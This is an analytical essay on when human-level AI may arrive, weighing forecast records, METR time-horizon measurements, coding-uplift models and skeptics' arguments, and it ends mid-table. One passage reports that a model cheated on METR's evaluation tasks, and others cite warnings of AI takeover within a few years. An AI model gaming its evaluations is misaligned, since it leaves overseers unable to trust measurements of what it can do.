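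Several prominent people have moved their dates earlier since the LEAP survey closed in May. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects revisions that followed a report on AI research by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take control from people within six to twelve months. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), from the same month, reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

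These revisions deserve attention because they follow evidence that the LEAP panelists did not have. But a list of people who changed their minds is a poor sample of opinion, because a researcher who looked at the same report and kept a forecast of 2050 had no reason to announce it. Mowshowitz himself says there are many skeptics.

### Predictions that came too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000. In the 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the singularity by 2021.

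In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. In each group, the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead. That range suits forecasters because it is close enough to interest people but far enough away that few will check the prediction.

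BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* reports that the philosopher Émile Torres questioned the AI surveys by citing research from 2012, saying that experts' long-term predictions had been no more accurate than the public's. If this refers to Armstrong and Sotala's work, it slightly overstates the finding. Many of the 95 predictions they studied had not yet come due, so they could compare the predicted dates but often not their accuracy. The similarity between experts' and non-experts' dates is still a problem for anyone who relies on expert authority. If expertise helped much, one would expect experts to give different dates from everyone else, or at least to agree more with one another.

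The 2023 survey put HLMI 24 years away, and LEAP's experts put AGI 24 years away. Both forecasts fall within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common, though this may be a coincidence. The surveyed researchers expected to wait about 45 years in 2016 and about 38 in 2022, so they at least have not kept giving the same number.

More recent predictions have also been too early, especially those by famous people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 4, 2026, five of its eleven predictions had come due, and four of those were wrong. They included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and an older one by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The one correct prediction was of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International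 Mathematical Olympiad. Five is a small sample, and loud predictions are likely to be extreme, so these results are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

### Predictions that came too late

Forecasts about what AI would be able to do by 2025 or 2026 have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI, had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

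| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None |

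Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most. He had not expected the FrontierMath score to reach 97% until 2030. He thinks superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. When they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked quite well.

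LEAP's forecasts for one measure went out of date before the survey closed. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The medians for experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 4 hours. On May 8, three days before answers were due, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

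The largest error concerned mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. These are seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which a foundation offered a million dollars each in 2000. The computer-checked proof came in November 2026, less than two years after the survey. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who had expected such rapid progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

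LEAP's experts had been deeply divided about the same milestone. Sarma and colleagues note that in 2025 a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%. Averaging their forecasts gives a sensible-looking middle number but hides that some of the experts had a much better idea of what was coming than others.

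Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and the same amount of progress from 10% would bring it to 20% rather than 12%. Steady progress can therefore look negligible until shortly before the benchmark is nearly solved.

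Researchers have also made errors in both directions about ordinary tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, respondents to the 2022 survey did not expect AI to be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could arguably do so in 2023. Grace's team asked about 18 tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and researchers gave later dates for 15 of them in 2023, evidently because they thought the 2016 forecasts had been too optimistic.

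### How much this record says about long-range dates

Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its arrival can be shown to be wrong only if it was too early. Simon's date passed in 1985, and everyone could see that he was wrong. If someone in 1965 had predicted 2200 and the right answer turns out to be 2035, nobody can count that as an error yet. A list of failed dates would therefore contain only early ones, even if most forecasters had been much too late. So we can't conclude from Simon and Good that people who predict human-level AI soon are usually wrong.

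Todd's scoring has a similar bias in the other direction. He published it in October 2026, two months before the end date of many of the forecasts. A forecast that has already been exceeded counts as an underestimate, but one that won't be reached by December doesn't yet count as an overestimate. Todd mentions one possible overestimate, his own forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies. The timing doesn't explain the FrontierMath result, where the score is almost three times what he forecast, but the final tally may be somewhat more favorable to the cautious forecasters.

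The recent errors are also less independent than they look, because FrontierMath, the programming benchmark and METR's software tasks all measure the same kind of improvement in the same models. If AI progress became faster than people expected in 2024, forecasters would have underestimated the results on all of them. Ten such errors are stronger evidence than one, but much weaker evidence than ten independent errors would be.

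Benchmark forecasts are also hard to compare with AGI forecasts because the two depend on different abilities. Mathematics surprised people because it was among AI's fastest-improving skills, but the date of HLMI depends on the slowest-improving one. A researcher could have been decades off on the Riemann hypothesis and still be right about when a robot will wire a house. Fast progress in mathematics and coding is more relevant to LEAP's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work, but that definition still covers far more than those two skills.

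Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but this doesn't settle whether human-level AI will arrive soon either. The effect might be small because AI is less capable than its benchmark scores suggest, which would be a reason to expect human-level AI later. It might also be small because companies take years to reorganize around a new technology, which would be almost no evidence about when human-level AI will exist.

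The Millennium Prize forecast is the strongest evidence that long-range forecasts can be far too late, because it was itself long-range rather than a guess about next year's benchmark. The researchers who made it knew the technology well and had seen two years of rapid progress since ChatGPT, but their date was still about 28 years too late. This is only one milestone, and people remember it because the error was so large. Still, it should make anyone hesitate to rule out 2030 because a median forecast is 2050.

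A good record on other subjects doesn't seem to protect forecasters from these errors either. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political events over a few months or years, and in Todd's comparison they underestimated AI more than the experts did. On LEAP they now give slightly earlier dates for AGI than the experts, so they appear to have learned from this. Both groups have recently underestimated AI progress, so it is reasonable to expect AGI somewhat earlier than their medians of 2047 and 2050, though we can't reliably infer from the record whether that means three years earlier or fifteen.

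## The case for an early arrival

The argument for expecting human-level AI within a few years rests mainly on extrapolation. It has four premises:

1. AI's measured abilities have risen along steady trends.
2. The inputs behind those trends, mainly computing power, money and better algorithms, can keep growing for some years.
3. If the trends continue that long, AI will reach a human-level threshold.
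4. AI now helps with AI research, which may bring the date forward.

The first three premises support an early date even without the fourth. Most of the evidence comes from software engineering, where progress is easy to measure because a computer can check whether a program works.

### METR's time horizon

A single benchmark is a poor way to follow progress over many years, because early models fail nearly all of its questions and new models pass nearly all of them a few years later. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) instead put easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long a skilled person needs to do them. They work at METR, whose report led several people to revise their forecasts in November.

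They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One is to identify which of four files is a particular kind of program, which takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

Professionals with about five years' relevant experience attempted most of these tasks. Kwa and colleagues defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. A single very slow attempt affects the geometric mean less than it affects an ordinary average. They had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

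AI agents then tried each task about eight times. They succeeded less often on longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a falling S-shaped curve to each agent's results. It gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The values of h and β are those that best fit the agent's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 80%, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

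Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, meaning it fails a fifth of the time at tasks that take a person 24 minutes. The success curve is symmetrical in ratios. Since 24 minutes is a fifth of two hours, the agent has a 20% chance of success on tasks five times longer than two hours, which take a person ten hours.

Very high reliability is harder to measure. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a 2025 paper on METR's data, considers whether an AI agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute of a task, which would give its success rate a half-life. If so, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. An AI that succeeded at half of all month-long tasks would then be 99% reliable only on tasks about two and a half hours long.

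An AI's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long the AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours, but it didn't have an even chance on every task of about that length. It always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

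### How fast the horizon has grown

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon is much shorter but grew at about the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

Growth has since been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), an update with 228 tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of the change came from the new tasks, since the old set gave 165 and 109 days. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to about 12.

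From there it takes about five doublings to reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work. That would happen in February 2027 at one doubling every 89 days, in September 2027 at one every 131 days, and in September 2028 at the original 207 days. Kwa and colleagues had expected a month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The tasks are much tidier than most jobs, however, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can score the result. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as an environment that changes during the task, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But models improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. If that holds for ordinary work, messiness would delay human-level AI without stopping progress towards it. Kwa and colleagues accept that it may not, and that progress may be slower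 on the work needed to automate a software engineer's whole job.

METR's human times may also make AI look more capable than it is, because the people it hired didn't know the code they were working on. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make real changes to METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon could therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work for an employee who knows the code.

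If the true horizon is ten times shorter than METR's figure, AI can do much less today than the figure suggests, but the forecast moves back by only 14 months, the time needed for 3.3 more doublings at 131 days each. A mistake about the growth rate would change the forecast more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, finds that the time a task takes humans is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. A doubling in that range may not represent the same improvement as a doubling elsewhere.

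### Where the measure stops being informative

METR has had trouble finding tasks long enough for the newest models. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Only five tasks took 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon was at the upper end of what the tasks could measure. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

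In June, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement, so the old tasks can't provide a single figure for how far AI has come since spring.

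METR has since added longer and more open-ended work. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its full title. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

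So the first premise is well supported for work that a computer can check, but there is much less of a trend to extrapolate for work that depends on judgment.

### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Money is the easiest input to follow. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Anthropic's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) had kept growing about tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion. Its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Such revenue helps pay for data centers, and the prospect of more attracts investors.

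Growth at that rate can't last. Three more years of it would turn $10 billion into $10 trillion, close to a tenth of what the world produces in a year. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) expected growth to slow soon, and used a rate of five- to sevenfold a year for their August forecasts. But the argument for an early arrival depends only on fast growth lasting a few more years, so a skeptic has to show that growth will end soon, which is much harder than showing that it must end eventually.

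Better algorithms are another input, since they let a company reach the same ability with less computing. Forecasters often combine the two as "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. In the model that Lifland and colleagues use, every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to an index of AI ability, so steady progress on the index requires effective compute to keep multiplying. If companies can't build data centers fast enough, progress slows, but better algorithms can keep it going.

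A more specific reason to expect a slowdown is that some of the recent speed probably comes from a shift that can't continue indefinitely. Since 2024, companies have moved a growing share of their computing into reinforcement learning. The amount used for reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the total while its share is small, but not once it takes up a large part of the budget. The horizon might then go back to doubling about every seven months, in which case the month-long horizon would arrive well over a year later than at the recent rate.

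No such slowdown had appeared by autumn 2026. The latest evidence, from inside Anthropic, suggests faster progress. A shortage of training data could still slow progress, and Lifland moved his forecast somewhat later for this reason. Models can generate practice problems and text for training, but companies may not be able to rely on this material in every field.

### A forecast from coding uplift

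Extrapolating the trend in time horizons gives a date for human-level AI only if we know which time horizon counts as human-level, and nobody does. In April, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would value more than its whole human software staff, would need an 80% time horizon of one year. He had previously said three years, but lowered his estimate because a new model impressed him.

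Either requirement is a long way from the 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR published in May. A working year is about 2,000 hours, more than nine doublings away. At Kokotajlo's estimate of one doubling every four months, that would take until about mid-2029. His median date in April was mid-2028, so he must have expected growth to speed up. How much it will speed up is one of the main things forecasters disagree about.

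Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In August they adopted a measure with a clearer finish line, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, and 2x means engineers get through the work twice as fast. Their simplest model assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially, and needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

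- a present uplift of 2x, so the excess is 1;
- a doubling time of five months for the excess;
- an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder, so the excess has to reach 19.

The excess must therefore grow 19-fold, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months. That puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026.

Here are the dates that the same calculation gives with other starting points and doubling times, keeping the threshold at 20x.

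| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | March 2030 |
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 | February 2032 |
| 1.04x | March 2029 | April 2030 | January 2034 |

The doubling time affects the date much more than the starting uplift or the threshold does, because doubling it doubles the whole wait. A starting excess of 3 is 75 times an excess of 0.04, but with a five-month doubling time the dates are only about two and a half years apart. The threshold matters even less. The group's full model puts it at 32x in the median case, which would add less than four months.

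It is also the least certain of the three numbers, since it assumes that uplift will grow at a constant rate from 2x to 20x. The last few tasks left to engineers may be the hardest to automate, in which case uplift could stall well below 20x. An engineer who still has to do a tenth of the original work can't become more than ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. Lifland and colleagues expect growth to speed up instead as AI becomes able to do the remaining tasks, but nobody has observed uplift in this range, so both predictions are guesses.

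The group also made forecasts from time horizons and from revenue, and was surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence, because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. The agreement gives the forecasts some support, but the three methods feed into the same larger model, and the forecasters admit they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that suited their existing views.

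### How much AI speeds up programmers now

Estimates of the present uplift vary widely. A METR study published in February 2026 found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 4x on average. Kokotajlo settled on 2x after considering both, along with a private estimate of 1.7x for AI research work as a whole.

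The staff survey has the opposite problem from METR's study. People who build a product and use it all day probably overrate it, and it is hard to judge how long work would have taken without help. The same surveys provide much of the evidence for the doubling time. Staff had reported 1.25x seven months earlier, so the excess over 1x had grown from 0.25 to 3. It had doubled about every two months, or every three and a half after correcting for one model that was unusually far ahead of the trend.

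Lifland and colleagues argue that a steady bias wouldn't change the measured growth rate. If staff always report three times the true excess, the reported excess still doubles as fast as the real one. That is true of a steady bias, but enthusiasm for coding agents may well have grown over those seven months, which would account for part of the trend. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

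A newer experiment avoids self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight working hours to speed up a program for training a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This is only the gain from using the better model, so the total uplift from AI on the task was larger if Opus 4.6 helped at all. The result suggests that 1.04x is much too low for current models, at least on a task where progress is easy to measure.

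### Three distributions

The three forecasters used their own judgment to adjust their full model's results. These were their dates for the Automated Coder as of August 2026.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

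The medians are a little over two years apart, but the 90% dates are forty years apart. Kokotajlo would be very surprised to reach 2031 without an Automated Coder, but Lifland wouldn't be, even though they worked on the same model and looked at the same evidence. Lifland chose later dates mainly because the model might contain mistakes nobody had found. He had made a similar adjustment to the group's previous model, and thinks the adjustment improved his forecast. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was overconfident, and lowered it to 60%.

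All three forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government restricted training or companies agreed to wait, the dates would be later, but that would not make the forecasts wrong. The forecasts also cover only coding, so even if an Automated Coder arrived in 2028, HLMI could still be decades away.

Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder also moved earlier during 2026, from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August.

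### Reality compared with *AI 2027*

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that describes how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's writers, explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028 and the others' medians were later. It suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

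A detailed scenario is useful partly because people can check it against events. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in April. They calculated that if progress continued at 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

This is a good result for a forecast that many readers would have thought wild. But the figure combines several measures, and uplift, the one most relevant to the argument, was far behind the others. This is partly because the forecasters have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. They also got some political events wrong. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one by mid-2026, which did not happen.

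### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The fourth premise had little direct evidence until November 5, when METR published the results of an eleven-week study inside Anthropic. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

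The estimate is uncertain. METR's central figure was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 if one includes models from all developers. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

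Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors. The redactions don't suggest that METR's main conclusions are wrong, since METR could still publish them, but readers have to trust its judgment on evidence that it found hard to interpret.

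METR's findings quickly changed the AI Futures forecasters' minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from those findings that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They would consider this achieved when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

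They reached the 2027 date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |

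These results are less independent than they look because they rely heavily on recent data from a single company. The size of the revision is also a reason for caution. The earlier model gave less than 4% to what then apparently happened, so it contained an important error, which the forecasters could not identify. They may have corrected it, or may now be giving too much weight to one report.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now argues that a likely cause of the speed-up is growth in Anthropic's compute for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as a cause. If he is right, much of the evidence for the fourth premise actually supports the second. Progress would still be faster, but it would depend on how quickly companies can buy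 more chips, and better AI researchers alone would not keep accelerating it.

His other objection is that automating AI research may not quickly lead to AI that matches experts in every field. METR measured progress toward automating AI research, and people who expect human-level AI to come late often accept that this will happen soon. But they doubt that an AI that excels at AI research could quickly build one that matches experts in every field, because it would need data from those fields that is slow to collect. The 35% to 65% estimate depends on an assumption about this later step, and METR's report contains no evidence on it.

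Other evidence from November suggests that AI has not yet reached human level. METR (2026) considered it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tried six models on the group's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard the group expects of employees.

Many people who doubt the most dramatic forecasts have still moved their own forecasts earlier. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) calls the report strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

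It is therefore reasonable to forecast, as a central estimate, that coding will be automated before 2030, and automated AI research could plausibly follow soon after. The case for human-level AI across all intellectual work by 2030 is weaker, because it assumes the trends also hold for kinds of work where nobody has measured them well.

### Christiano and the company leaders

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Forbes Australia reported. In an interview the same month, he called for a pause until researchers are much better at making AI safe and secure. He didn't give a date for HLMI, but a takeover would require AI that could outmaneuver people and governments, so he evidently thinks such AI may well exist by 2029.

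*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its own successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman's remark in December about "the eve of the singularity" implies that he expects enormous progress soon.

Both men lead companies that need investors to believe in rapid progress, and Anthropic recently sold shares to the public for the first time. This is a good reason to discount their forecasts, but it doesn't explain everything they say. A call to slow down is an odd way to attract investors, although a company near the front might benefit from rules that held its rivals back. Anthropic also claimed less in public than its evidence supported. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports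 that in the private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

Another reason to listen to researchers at these companies is that some of them expect an Automated Coder by 2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this is slight evidence for it, because if no researchers there expected it, that would be good evidence against it. The evidence is only slight because people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to take jobs at companies trying to build it.

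## The case for a later arrival

People who expect human-level AI to come late mostly accept that AI is improving quickly at coding and mathematics. They give three reasons for thinking the rest will take longer. Current methods may be unable to produce some abilities that human-level AI needs. The computing power, money and data behind recent progress may run short. And people may take decades to put new abilities to use. These reasons are independent, and some people who hold one reject another.

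### Abilities that current methods may not produce

The argument from missing abilities has three steps. First, human-level AI needs some ability that people have, such as learning a job by doing it. Second, language models trained as they are today won't acquire that ability, however large they become. Third, researchers will need a long time to find a method that works. Most of the debate is about the second step, but even if the first two steps are right, human-level AI could still come early if researchers find a method quickly.

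The usual evidence that experts accept the second step is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging the methods of early 2025, and it is hard to say how much of the progress since then counts as scaling up those methods. The question was also about methods rather than dates, so someone who expected a better method within five years could have given the same answer as someone who expected to wait fifty.

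The best-known holder of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said the AI industry was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". He thinks AI needs a *world model*, which predicts how the system's actions would change the world. A robot with a good world model could predict the results of several plans and carry out the best one. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building such systems and has raised over $1 billion. He therefore has a financial interest in language models falling short of human-level intelligence, just as the leaders of other AI companies have one in the models reaching it.

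In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun pointed out that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams while robots still struggle with chores that a 10-year-old can do without training, according to Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*. On the same occasion, he said that today's AI mostly replays knowledge that people have accumulated, but conceded that mathematics and software development are exceptions, as reported by Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. Those fields matter most to people who expect AI to speed up its own development.

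LeCun supports his view with a calculation reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (Yang, 2026). A large language model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each, or somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore taken in as much data through sight as the largest models have from text.

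The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that text is insufficient. If the child and the model have had the same amount of data, the difference between them must come from the kind of data or from how well each learns from it. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of those 115 terabytes and still develop ordinary human intelligence, so sight can't be essential. LeCun's conclusion also applies only to models trained on text alone, and companies now train models on images and on the results of the models' own actions in software.

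François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he stresses learning from few examples. By this definition, a system that has practiced a task a million times shows little intelligence by doing it well. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of puzzles meant to test this. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his complaint that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field into language models. He said this in 2024, when language models did very badly on his puzzles.

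The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought the missing ability was learning on the job. Patel (2025) argued in June of that year that large companies were holding back from AI because it was hard to get normal human labor out of a language model, not because their managers were stodgy. An employee becomes useful over months by picking up context and learning from small failures, but a model starts each session where it started the last one. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next one.

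He added a second argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If AI were close to learning as people do, he wrote, that effort would be pointless, because it could learn these skills on the job. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had made a similar point on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* the month before, saying that models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

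One reply is that learning on the job may not need a new kind of learning. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, called it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". A model can already use whatever information its user gives it. If software kept good records of past work and supplied the right ones at the right time, the model would act as if it had learned, even though its internal connections stayed fixed. Interconnects predicted something that feels like rapid adaptation in about 2027. Supplying records this way would probably be enough for jobs where experience consists of facts that someone could write down. The argument is less convincing for skills that people can't put into words, such as an editor's ear for a bad sentence.

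Another reply to Patel is that companies may teach skills one at a time because doing so is profitable now, whether or not a better method is close. They could also use AI to search for that method. The argument's third step assumes that human researchers will search for it at their usual pace, but METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up some of that work.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that the main gap between current AI and human-level AI is reliability. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus respond to an essay in *Nature* that claimed AI already had human-level intelligence. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that good benchmark scores don't establish this. They compare this to a 1964 experiment in which pigeons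 learned to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't. The pigeons succeeded with pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people.

The case for a later arrival also draws on an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models gave confident answers. An employer can't easily rely on an assistant that is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. But the experiment tested particular models, which could improve, and it doesn't show that the method behind them can't produce caution.

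### Which of their predictions have failed

Some of these arguments implied predictions definite enough to check.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: no language model will learn from text that pushing a table also moves the things on it | Wrong by 2023 |
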